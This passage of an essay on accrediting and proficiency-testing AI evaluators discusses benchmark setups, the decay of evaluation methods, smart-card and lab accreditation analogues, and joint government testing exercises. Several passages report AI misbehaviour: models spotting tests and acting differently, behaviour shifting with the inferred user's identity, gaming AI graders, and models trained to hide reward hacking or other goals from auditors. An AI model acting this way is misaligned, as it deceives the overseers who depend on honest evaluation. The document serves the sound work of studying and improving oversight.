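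ARC Prize had deliberately chosen a plain setup to compare companies' models on equal terms. Its co-founder François Chollet replied that software built to solve the benchmark is off limits, but general-purpose settings that any customer can use are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September ARC Prize decided to publish results from both setups.

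ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best run cost about $26,000 on the standard setup and about $19,000 on the better, adapted one. On the standard setup, the model's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending only on how much it reasoned. The choice of setup can also change which model comes first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2%, but GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to reach 100% on the adapted one.

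Age explains only part of this, because a tester could already have used the two settings when OpenAI ran its comparison. But an assessor who approved the standard setup in March as a good way to find out what models can do would have had to reconsider by August.

OpenAI had good reason to find the error in ARC-AGI-3 because a low score on a public leaderboard is embarrassing. Developers have less reason to look for errors that make their models seem safer, so evaluators of dangerous capabilities cannot count on developers to correct those errors.

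Grading methods can go out of date in a similar way. Evaluators often have one model grade another's answers because human grading is too slow. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If so, a grader that agreed with human experts about last year's models may overrate this one, and evaluators would have to check the grader against human experts again.

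### Assumptions about validity

An evaluation is useful only if the model behaves in the test much as it would in use. In 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars training programme tested whether models could tell testing from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the researchers used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, ranging from simple chats to complex work with software tools, and found leading models surprisingly good at recognising tests. A model that notices a test may hide an ability, so this awareness can distort capability tests as well as alignment tests.

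For Transluce's August 2026 study of how models treat different users, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, assembled 280 user identities in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI;
- invented people with the same employers;
- celebrities from outside AI;
- invented members of the American public.

The researchers ran Anthropic's Claude in its coding tool, Claude Code, and put each identity where it might normally appear, such as in the account's email address and a memory file. They then gave Claude four tasks, using the same set of about a hundred items per task under every identity. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard question, grade an answer, and respond to a borderline harmful request.

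Claude's confidence in its predicted behaviour was an average of 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI people than with the general public, and its estimated chance of solving hard questions was 1.5 points lower. Its grades were 0.11 lower on a ten-point scale. The shifts were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence was 5 points lower, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat borderline requests from the linguist Emily Bender as suspicious. The researchers found no sign that anyone had sought this treatment.

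Zhong and colleagues then compared 24 models from six families, using only five identities. Askell's identity lowered confidence in 22 of the 24, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. When they ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, Askell ranked only 45th by the size of the overall effect. An invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ranked second. An evaluator's email address could therefore influence its results, and no single list of names to avoid would work for every model.

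These results matter more for alignment evaluation than for counting how often a model steals a file. Most of the measurements were of what models said in reply to fixed prompts, rather than how well they did difficult work. In a pilot, several tasks with fairly objective answers showed no effect.

Evaluators could once detect some of this by reading the model's reasoning. When the user was identified as Askell, GLM-4.6 mentioned who the user was in 64% of its reasoning records and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30%. Both models were released in autumn 2025. In the latest Claude and GPT models the figure was below 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. A check that was useful in late 2025 had stopped working on several leading models by August 2026.

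*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) argues that standard political questionnaires partly measure how a model adapts to the person it infers is asking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the questions people ask to find out whether they are talking to an AI are far more diverse than machine-generated ones. A test that uses only generated questions may therefore miss much of what people ask in practice.

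Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need a way to sample a model's behaviour when it has not detected that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that sampling ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they happen. Until researchers settle this disagreement, an accreditation body cannot treat the use of either approach as evidence that an evaluator is competent.

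### General skills

The statistics will not change, so ten failures in a row in 2032 will still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%. Stating test conditions will also remain useful, because readers need them to make sense of two scores for one model, as in the ARC-AGI-3 results.

Findings about containment, which means keeping a model from reaching systems outside the test, go out of date sooner. The principles of isolating a computer are stable, but isolation that holds one model may not hold another that is better at hacking. Even for a set of puzzle games, ARC Prize thought it worth recording in September 2026 that it had seen no evidence of GPT-6 Astra trying to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it could run code. An assessor could reasonably rely on a four-year-old finding that an evaluator's staff understand statistics, but a finding of the same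 age that their sandbox is secure would be worth much less.

### How long standards take

A new ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. ISO then reviews it at least every five years to decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. If a committee had begun work in March 2026 on a standard that required evaluators to use ARC-AGI-3, it would publish the standard in about March 2029, two and a half years after a model scored 99.9% on that benchmark, and might not review it until 2034.

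Standards can also be published after the work they govern has begun. Anthropic had held its certificate for about six months when ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, on 7 July 2025. On the five-year schedule, the standard's first review is due by mid-2030.

The delay matters less for ISO/IEC 42006 than it would for a manual of hacking tests, because most of the standard's requirements concern auditors' training, independence and procedures. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, has also stayed relevant. Its current edition came out in 2017, 12 years after the previous one, but its rule that laboratories must validate their own methods applies to tests of AI models as well as tests of concrete. A slow process suits requirements for general skills, but an accreditation body would have to keep lists of test sets or elicitation techniques in separate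 documents that it can change faster.

### An illustration of decay

A simple model shows how much the interval between renewals matters. It is an illustration, not an estimate from data. Suppose an accreditation covers many methods, half of those still current become outdated every $h$ months, and the accreditation body brings the whole list up to date every $T$ months. The share still current $t$ months after a renewal is $2^{-t/h}$, and the average over the cycle is

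$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T 2^{-t/h}\,dt=\frac{h\,(1-2^{-T/h})}{T\ln 2}.$$

With $h = 12$, the results are:

| Months between renewals | Average share current | Share current just before renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 28% | 3% |
| 24 | 54% | 25% |
| 12 | 72% | 50% |

The first two rows match the longest full cycle and the longest gap between assessments that ISO/IEC 17011 allows. Renewing the whole list every year would still leave more than a quarter of its methods out of date on average. To keep an average of 90% of the methods current, the accreditation body would have to renew the list a little more often than every four months.

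Nobody has measured $h$. The record of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it is well below twelve months for prominent test sets, although developers may train for famous tests in ways they wouldn't for obscure ones. The result depends only on the ratio of $T$ to $h$, so if methods lasted half as long, yearly renewal would achieve just 54%.

The model's assumption that each renewal makes the whole list current is too optimistic. If the assessors' own criteria are already a year old, every figure in the table halves, and yearly renewal gives an average of 36%. The smooth decline is also unrealistic, because a single discovery about how AI models respond to testers can undermine many methods at once, and months may then pass without another.

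In other ways the accreditation model is too pessimistic. It counts a method as either current or outdated, but a test that the best AI models have mastered may still be useful for weaker ones. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored only 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in October 2026, according to ARC Prize. The accreditation model also leaves out what evaluators learn between renewals. It describes how much of the accreditation is still informative, and a good evaluator will often know much more than its certificate reflects.

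### How outdated criteria misjudge evaluators

Suppose an accreditation body had required evaluators, from April 2026, to use ARC Prize's standard setup to measure what models can do. In August, two evaluators test GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. One follows the rule and reports 13.3%. The other keeps the model's reasoning between moves and reports 38.3%, which is closer to what the model can achieve for an ordinary customer. An assessor who applies the rule as written would fail the second evaluator for using a better technique and pass the first, whose technique is obsolete.

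An accreditation body is much more likely to hear about an evaluator it failed unfairly than about one it passed wrongly. An evaluator who loses accreditation for improving a method will complain, and can show the higher score the new method produced as evidence. When an evaluator passes with an obsolete method, nobody involved has much reason to object, because the evaluator keeps its accreditation and, in a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer gets a reassuring result. An accreditation body that waits for complaints before changing its criteria will tend to miss these wrongful passes, which matter more for safety.

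A strict rule also wastes good evaluators' time, because they may keep running the old test for the assessor while using a better one for their real conclusions. Letting them depart from the rule would avoid this, but an evaluator could then also raise the score by giving the model software that already contains knowledge of the games. The assessor would need more than a higher score to tell whether the evaluator had improved elicitation or helped the model with the answers.

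## Ways to keep an accreditation current

An accreditation body must let good evaluators improve their methods without letting weak ones pass off careless work as improvement. Other fields have tried four arrangements. A laboratory can change its own methods within agreed limits. A committee can revise the technical documents that support a standard while the standard itself stays the same. The criteria can describe the result an evaluator must achieve and let the evaluator choose the method. Or recognition can lapse, on a set date or after some event, until the evaluator shows its competence again.

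### Flexible scope

The imaginary laboratory's scope names the third edition of its forty networks. If new models solved ten of those networks every time and the laboratory replaced those ten, the fourth edition would fall outside the accreditation until assessors had examined it. Laboratories in older fields ran into the same delay. Steffen (2002) pointed out in *The flexible scope of accreditation* that a rigid scope can stop a laboratory from responding quickly to customers, even when its new method uses the same measurement principle as the old one.

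Under a flexible scope, a laboratory can change its test methods itself and claim accreditation for a changed method before anyone has assessed the change, according to ANSI's *Flexible Scope of Accreditation for Laboratories*. In return, the accreditation body examines in advance how the laboratory develops and validates methods, and how it uses its existing ones.

European Accreditation's *EA Requirements for the Accreditation of Flexible Scopes* (2023) sets out the procedure. Suppose the imaginary laboratory's scope now covers its current networks and tools, whatever the edition, and a developer wants it to test a model that works best with a new kind of tool. The laboratory would:

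1. check that the job lies within its agreed limits, and warn the developer that it cannot issue an accredited report until the new method is ready;
2. confirm that it has the staff and equipment, and build the new tools;
3. validate them, for example by running one model with both the old and the new tools on practice networks;
4. have an authorised member of staff approve the method, and add it to a list of accredited activities that it must normally show to anyone who asks;
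5. test the developer's model and issue the report.

If the validation fails, the laboratory has to find out why, tell the developer, and either repair the method or narrow its own limits. Assessors review the change only later, when they check the validation, staff training and working instructions for a sample of the new methods. The sample is larger where the risk is greater. If they find bad management, the accreditation body can reduce the flexibility or withdraw it.

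According to ILAC, an accreditation body must have adequate confidence that a laboratory can perform every service in its scope. With a flexible scope, that includes services the laboratory has not developed yet. Accreditation bodies can reasonably trust a water laboratory to add one more pesticide to its tests, but an AI laboratory would be harder to trust with new tests. European Accreditation tells its members to consider how stable the laboratory's technical staff are and how well the accreditation body itself knows the work, and it warns that nobody may yet fully know what competence a new activity requires. A twelve-person laboratory in a field that few assessors understand would do badly on both criteria. European accreditation bodies may refuse to offer flexible scopes at all.

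A flexible scope has limits. The imaginary laboratory could not add alignment evaluation to its list of hacking tests, because that would take it outside the area the assessors had examined. Some work may not fit a flexible scope however widely the accreditation body draws it. Slides from 2015 by EPPO, the plant-health organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, record feedback from accreditation bodies about laboratories that identify plant pests. The bodies said a flexible scope could cover testing a sample for a particular pest, but not working out what is wrong with a plant when nobody knows what to look for. They put that kind of diagnosis outside ISO/IEC 17025 altogether, because it depends on expertise. METR's search of OpenAI's training run for misbehaviour that the company's monitors had missed looks much more like diagnosis than like testing for a particular pest.

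The main weakness of a flexible scope is the time between a change and its inspection. If the laboratory changes its tools every three months and assessors return after two years, they will find eight changes. If one of those was a mistake, assessors who pick two at random have a one-in-four chance of examining it, and by then the laboratory may have spent more than a year issuing accredited reports that relied on it. Assessors would do better to start with changes that lowered the measured ability of models, since no developer is likely to have complained about those.

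### A stable standard with separate technical documents

Smart-card evaluators break into the chips in bank cards and passports. They may fire a laser at a chip to make it miscalculate, or measure its power consumption to work out a secret key. New attacks appear regularly, but the standard used for the evaluations, the Common Criteria, covers the security of any IT product and doesn't describe specific attacks on chips.

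Tony Boswell, a security evaluator since 1987, wrote in a 2012 abstract for CARDIS's *Workshop on Physical Attacks* that generic criteria give every evaluation the same structure but cannot ensure that two laboratories reach consistent results, or that either tries attacks close to the state of the art. Chip makers, card makers, laboratories and certifiers had formed a group to deal with this. According to Merle's *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, one of its aims was to make evaluation results comparable. Its successor, the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS), works from a collection of attack methods and maintains a scale for rating how hard an attack is. Schröder, presenting for the group, explained that an evaluator cannot simply cite an example from the collection, but has to demonstrate the attack to show that it applies to the product.

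The European Union's version of the scale appears in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency. The evaluator awards points for the time an attack takes, the expertise and equipment it needs, the attacker's knowledge of the chip and access to it, and any use of special samples. She does this twice, once for working out the attack ("identification") and once for repeating it on another card by following a script ("exploitation"), and adds up all the points. A higher total means a harder attack. The points for time are:

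| Time needed | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| Over a month | 5 | 8 |

An attack that took three weeks to work out and two days to repeat would get 3 + 4 = 7 points for time. In exceptional cases, evaluators with a sound basis for extrapolating can award extra points for attacks that would take more than four months.

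The scale also allows for attacks getting easier as knowledge spreads. When a laboratory invents a new type of attack, the effort of inventing it counts towards the rating at first. After a date that the certification body sets, evaluators stop counting that effort, so the same attack scores fewer points and the unaltered chip looks less secure. AI evaluators could use a similar rule. A team may spend six months building software that draws out a dangerous ability, but once someone publishes the software, an amateur can reach that ability in an afternoon. The method is already used beyond hardware. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, describes a group of experts that rates software attacks in the same way.

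**Who updates the documents.** Smart-card evaluation in the EU now comes under a certification scheme called EUCC. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), the European Cybersecurity Certification Group endorses "state-of-the-art documents" and ENISA publishes them. They bind laboratories only after the Commission has added them to the regulation. The latest revision of the rating document went through these steps:

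| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | The experts' version 3.2.1 appears |
| February 2025 | An EU version based on it is ready |
| 11 March 2025 | The certification group endorses the EU version |
| 4 August to 3 October 2025 | The Commission takes comments on a draft amendment |
| 8 December 2025 | The Commission adopts the amendment |
| 29 December 2025 | The amendment enters into force |

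The dates of the experts' version and the comment period come from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) and the European Commission's *Draft Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2025). The whole process took about 22 months for a revision that clarified some rules on access to information and added a reference to another document. If half of AI evaluation methods became outdated every twelve months, as in the earlier illustration, only 28% of the methods on a list would still be current after 22 months.

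The experts do not revise the document very often either. Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013) was version 2.9, and the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) was version 3.1. ENISA's edition is to be updated "whenever needed", with no set timetable. This pace is tolerable for smart cards because the document describes broad families of attack and evaluators have to go beyond it. The regulation also allows a laboratory or certifier to depart from a state-of-the-art document in exceptional cases, if the national cybersecurity authority approves.

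A laboratory first needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025. To evaluate products at the scheme's "high" level, it also needs authorisation from the national authority, which must at least interview its staff and review one pilot evaluation. ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart Cards and Similar Devices* (2023) describes what the authority should expect. Evaluators must know the standard attacks, be able to adapt and combine them for a particular chip, and be able, in principle, to think of new ones. The laboratory must own most of the equipment, which includes lasers and microscopes.

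The European Commission revised the rating document in 2025 but kept the 2023 version of these minimum requirements (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462*, 2025). The arrangement should work this way, because a requirement that evaluators be able to invent attacks stays useful long after any particular attack has become routine.

The rules for renewal are less convincing. An authorisation can last as long as the accreditation, and the laboratory does not need another pilot evaluation to renew it. Visits from other certification bodies, whose teams question evaluators about specific attack methods, partly make up for this. But under these rules, an AI testing laboratory that qualified on a 2026 model could renew in 2031 without showing any assessor a complete test of a newer model.

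### Candidates for AI's technical documents

Governments have started to write guidance that could serve the same purpose for AI. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. The network is made up of government AI institutes, and its ten members include Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU. *Best Practice* covers automated tests, in which software, often another model, grades the answers.

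Much of its advice is specific enough for an assessor to check. Evaluators should keep full logs, label each version of a test, and compare an AI grader's marks with human marks on a representative sample. They should divide the test items into separate sets, with a handful for exploring, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final result. This would correct the imaginary laboratory's mistake of tuning its tools on the networks it uses for scoring. It would also leave only eight to twelve of the forty networks for the final result, a small number for a claim about company networks in general. The advice gives the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a laboratory with so few networks would have good reason to build more.

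The guidance would also have prevented the unfair failure in the ARC-AGI-3 example. Under it, evaluators should always grade models' outputs in the same way, but they may vary the prompts and settings when measuring the most a model can do.

The network's guidance, however, does not cover tests of agents, tests of safeguards, uplift studies, or tests of how a model tends to behave. The imaginary laboratory tests agents, so its main service falls outside the guidance, although the network notes that many of the practices still apply. For agents, the network refers readers to other documents, including NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The network cites it as an initial public draft.

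An accreditation body could not adopt the network's guidance as it stands. Nearly all of it is worded as what evaluators "should" do, and it does not specify which practices an evaluator with little money should put first. Somebody would have to decide which items are compulsory and also keep them up to date, because the guidance has no revision schedule. California's SB 813, by contrast, makes revision a legal duty. The smart-card experts had a shared list of attacks and a shared scale, but AI evaluators have not yet agreed on either.

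### Criteria that describe the outcome

A committee has less to revise if the criteria do not mention methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has moved in this direction with an approach called principles-based assurance. Under an older scheme, Commercial Product Assurance, the NCSC wrote detailed requirements for each type of product, and laboratories checked products against them. That worked poorly for products that fitted no existing type. In the newer approach, the assessor starts from a general security principle, breaks it down into claims about the product, and judges whether the evidence supports each claim. The assessor then gives a reasoned judgement of the remaining risks, and the buyer decides whether to accept them.

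An accreditation body could assess evaluators in the same way. It might adopt the principle that an evaluator's result should not greatly understate what a determined attacker could get from the model. The imaginary laboratory would then have to support claims such as these:

- Its tools work at least as well as those that any customer of the developer can use.
- More attempts and more computing time had stopped improving the result.
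- Staff read the failed attempts and ruled out refusals and broken tools.
- Someone outside the testing team tried to beat the result and failed.

The principle could stay the same for years even though the evidence would change with every new model. The evaluator who kept to ARC-AGI-3's standard setup would have failed on the first claim.

When accreditation rests on an assessor's judgement, two competent assessors may disagree about the same evidence, and a laboratory that has lost its accreditation will find it hard to appeal. Evaluators who write well also have an advantage over those who test well. Much depends on what the assessor knows. Anyone can see when a list of methods is out of date, but an assessor whose knowledge dates from 2024 may not realise it, and will accept evidence that stopped being persuasive two years ago. Worked examples would help, particularly borderline cases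 with the reasons for each decision, but the accreditation body would have to keep replacing them, so it would still need a committee of experts.

### Recognition that lapses

All three arrangements rely on someone noticing that a method has gone out of date. A simpler safeguard is to require evaluators to requalify. This can be slow, as the US rules for cryptographic modules (the hardware and software that encrypt data) show. Federal agencies may use only modules that have passed a validation programme, in which an accredited laboratory tests the module and government reviewers then check the laboratory's report.

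The programme worked for years to FIPS 140-2, a standard from 2001. NIST's parent department approved its successor, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019, and laboratories could submit modules under the new standard from September 2020. NIST set 21 September 2026, seven and a half years after the approval, as the date on which the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates would move to a historical list. Agencies could keep modules on that list in existing systems but should not choose them for new ones.

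Much of the trouble came from a backlog that left many vendors waiting more than a year for reviewers to reach their reports. To shorten the wait, NIST began giving some modules interim validations that lasted two years instead of five. Vendors also need approval for changes to a validated module, so a customer may have to choose between a validated version with a known flaw and a repaired version still awaiting approval.

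AI evaluators could face a similar queue if a new class of model reopened every accreditation at once. Suppose twenty evaluators hold accreditation and the accreditation body has enough experts to reassess two a month. The last evaluator would wait ten months, longer than it took scores on ARC-AGI-3 to rise from under 1% to 100%. If accreditation lapsed in the meantime, a government would lose most of its approved evaluators just when it needed them to test the new models. If accreditation continued unchanged, readers would have no warning that the evaluators' skills might be out of date. The accreditation body could instead keep each accreditation in force and publish a note with it that the evaluator has not yet shown its competence on the new class of model.

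Reassessments can also be narrower than the original assessment. EUCC has a procedure for a certified product that has not changed but faces new kinds of attack. The same laboratory reuses the earlier results that still apply and concentrates on what the new attacks may have affected. The certification body then confirms the certificate, withdraws it or issues a new one. An accreditation body could similarly check an evaluator's elicitation and sandbox against a new model, and leave its record-keeping until the next ordinary visit.

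The accreditation body has to be able to observe the event that reopens an accreditation without relying on evaluators to report it. The event should also be rare. A rule that reopened accreditations with every record score on ARC-AGI-3 would have kept assessors busy throughout the second half of 2026. Better candidates include a model reaching the top of the scale on the tests in an evaluator's scope, a sandbox escape, or a published finding that a common check no longer works.

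### Which arrangement suits which kind of competence

These arrangements work best in combination:

| Kind of competence | Most suitable arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Particular test sets | Flexible scope | Only the laboratory can replace tests as fast as models solve them |
| Elicitation and grading | A principle about the result, with examples that experts revise several times a year | The best technique depends on the model |
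| Assumptions about validity | Reassessment after an event | One discovery can undermine many laboratories' methods at once |
| General skills | A stable standard and ordinary visits | Statistics and record-keeping change little |

Elicitation is the least certain entry. A flexible scope would let laboratories change their techniques faster than any committee could, but assessors find mistakes in elicitation the hardest to see. Containment belongs with validity, since assessors would have to recheck a sandbox for each more capable model.

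### Who sets the examination?

Under a flexible scope, the laboratory designs, validates and approves the method itself, then adds it to the list. Critics can fairly object that this lets evaluators judge their own methods. European Accreditation acknowledges that it places more of the responsibility on the laboratory.

Expert committees can also have conflicts of interest. Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* describes JHAS as "industry-led". Eurosmart, a trade association, runs the group, and one of its directors works for STMicroelectronics, which makes the kind of chip the laboratories attack. A chip maker has a reason to resist adding an attack that breaks its products. But its competitors, the laboratories and the certifiers also belong to the group, and a separate body must endorse the EU version. A committee on frontier AI would have less protection against such conflicts,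 since only a handful of companies build the models and they employ many of the people who know most about testing them. The network's guidance has an advantage here because government institutes wrote it.

The objection is much weaker if the laboratory chooses its method but somebody else decides how to check it. The imaginary laboratory could build any tools it liked, and the accreditation body would then pick the model and the unseen practice networks on which the laboratory had to show that the tools worked. The laboratory should also write down what would count as success before it sees any results. The network already recommends a similar practice called "preregistration", in which evaluators agree on the experiments and draft the report before they start work on the model.

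An accreditation body could go further by letting evaluators immediately adopt changes that raise the measured ability of models, but requiring approval for changes that lower it, because an evaluator under pressure from a developer is more likely to err toward low scores. This rule would delay some honest corrections. If the laboratory found and removed a password in a readable file on one of its networks, scores would fall for a good reason, but the laboratory would have to keep reporting the inflated figure, with a warning, until an assessor approved the change.

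## Testing the evaluators themselves

An accreditation body could give the imaginary laboratory a model whose abilities the body already knew and see whether the laboratory found them. The body could then rely much less on the laboratory's documents and its staff's credentials. Laboratories in older fields regularly take tests like this, called proficiency tests, which compare a laboratory's results with a known answer or with other laboratories' results on the same item.

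*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends proficiency tests for AI evaluators too. (Several American laws and bills call an officially recognised AI auditor an "independent verification organization".) Evaluators would have to show that they can design an evaluation, apply its methods, interpret the results, and recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. Nobody has yet set up the institutions to run such tests.

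### How a proficiency test works

ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of the organisations that run proficiency tests, which are called providers. For water laboratories, a provider might add a known amount of lead to a tank of water, post a bottle to each laboratory, and compare the amounts they report. A companion standard, ISO 13528, covers the statistics. The usual score is

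$$z = \frac{x - X}{\sigma},$$

where $x$ is the laboratory's result, $X$ is the assigned value (the provider's best estimate of the right answer), and $\sigma$ is the spread that the provider allows between competent laboratories. The usual cut-offs are 2 and 3:

| Size of $z$, ignoring its sign | Verdict | What the laboratory should do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | Satisfactory | Nothing |
| Between 2 and 3 | Questionable | Look for a cause |
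| 3 or more | Unsatisfactory | Find the cause and correct it |

If competent laboratories' results follow a normal distribution around $X$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, about 5% of them will score outside ±2 by chance, and about 0.3% outside ±3.

Suppose a provider gives several AI laboratories the same model and the same simulated company networks. The assigned value is a success rate of 0.45, the allowed spread is 0.06, and the imaginary laboratory reports 0.62. Its score is

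$$z = \frac{0.62 - 0.45}{0.06} = 2.83,$$

a questionable result, and nearly an unsatisfactory one.

The verdict depends heavily on how the provider chose $\sigma$. If the provider used the spread of the participants' results, the test would be easier to pass when participants disagreed widely. With a $\sigma$ of 0.12, the same result gives a $z$ of 1.4, and the laboratory does not have to explain it.

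The assigned value is harder to get right. The provider of the water test knows how much lead it added, but no provider knows an ordinary model's hacking ability in advance. It would probably have to use the participants' average, which would be imprecise because few organisations do this work. With five laboratories and a spread of 0.06, the average is uncertain by about $0.06/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.027$. Allowing for that lowers the imaginary laboratory's $z$ to about 2.6.

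The provider must also make sure that everyone tests the same thing. This is harder with an AI model than with bottles filled from one tank, because two laboratories may be using different versions of the model, or copies that a hosting company has compressed to save money. Either difference can change the scores.

### Why agreement is a poor target

A water laboratory that reports far more lead than the provider added has made a mistake, but an AI laboratory that reports far more hacking ability than its peers may just have built better tools. If a determined attacker could also succeed 62% of the time, the laboratory that reported 62% is right and those clustered around 45% are understating the danger. Yet under the scoring rule, the laboratory with the right answer is the one that has to look for an error. After a few rounds, laboratories that wanted to keep their accreditation would learn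 to use the same ordinary tools as everyone else.

A high score can also be wrong, for example if the laboratory tuned its tools on the scoring networks or the model found a stray password. The provider can check by running the laboratory's tools on networks that no participant has seen. If the 62% is confirmed, the provider should raise the assigned value to 0.62. A laboratory that reported 0.45 would then have a $z$ of −2.83 and, rather than the high-scoring laboratory, would have to look for a cause.

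This makes the provider's job much harder, because the provider needs engineers who can run and judge the best participant's tools. But without that check, a proficiency test of dangerous-capability evaluators could do harm by rewarding them for being average.

### What the joint exercises found

Government AI institutes have tested the same models and compared their results several times. They were studying methods, so no institute could pass or fail, but the results show problems that a proficiency test would face.

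In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the United States got 96.4%, Britain 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%. The institutes shared their code and read one another's transcripts. They found that their software extracted the model's answers in different ways and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, so comparing results had exposed a real error behind the outlying score.

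On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the institutes deliberately put different amounts of work into their prompts. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The $z$ column is illustrative and uses the institutes' average, 77.8, as the assigned value and an allowed spread of 2 points.

| Institute | Prompting | F1 score | Illustrative $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
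| Britain | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 | −2.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 | −0.2 |
| United States | Detailed instructions refined for this test, reasoning before the answer | 82.7 | +2.4 |

A provider that scored evaluators by how well their results agreed would have passed only Singapore and questioned the American result, although the American institute had worked hardest to get the model's best performance. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes preferred to report the range of scores that different amounts of effort produced. An accreditation body could ask evaluators to report such a range too, because it shows how much the result depends on the tester.

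The second exercise dealt with how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2025).

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two models acted as agents, two others graded them, and people then checked the grades. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one AI grader disagreed with the human graders about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. For most languages the AI graders were too lenient, because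 they missed nuances and inconsistencies. If every laboratory in a proficiency test used the same lenient grader, their results would agree closely even though they were all wrong.

Britain led the work on hacking, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. The British, Australian and EU testers ran two open models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, and on 79 tasks from InterCode, an easier set. They first confirmed that they all had the same setup, then each changed different settings.

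Most of the changes mattered less than expected. One model did worse at a higher "temperature", a setting that makes its output more random. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), led to almost no more tasks being solved. The choice between Cybench and InterCode made the biggest difference to the scores. Chance also had a large effect. On about half of the InterCode tasks, a model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so two laboratories that ran each task once could easily get different results even if neither made a mistake.

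The testers also found faults in the simulated computers, such as missing files, in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. The tasks were still solvable in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores. A $z$-score would not reveal this, because a fault in a shared test lowers every participant's result. More generally, Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator can properly apply a method that cannot support the conclusion.

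The full report on the third exercise came out in January 2026. At its Seoul meeting that July, the network discussed open problems in testing agents and planned more guidance on it, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That account mentions no new joint exercise.

### Planting the answer

A provider can know the right answer if it plants the answer itself. Researchers do this by training a model to have a particular flaw and giving it to auditors who do not know what the flaw is. In a March 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, human teams audited a model with a hidden objective. The objective was "reward hacking", which means getting high marks in training by exploiting mistakes in the marking, and the researchers had also trained the model to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that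 three of the four teams found the objective.

A game like this tests the whole job of auditing, including the choice of what to investigate. But players can't repeat it, because they learn the answer, and results from a single model are weak evidence of how a team would do on a different flaw.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent audit them. Some models subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy, for example, and others gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

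The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many text openings for the audited model to continue. The continuations sometimes revealed things that the audited model would not disclose in conversation.

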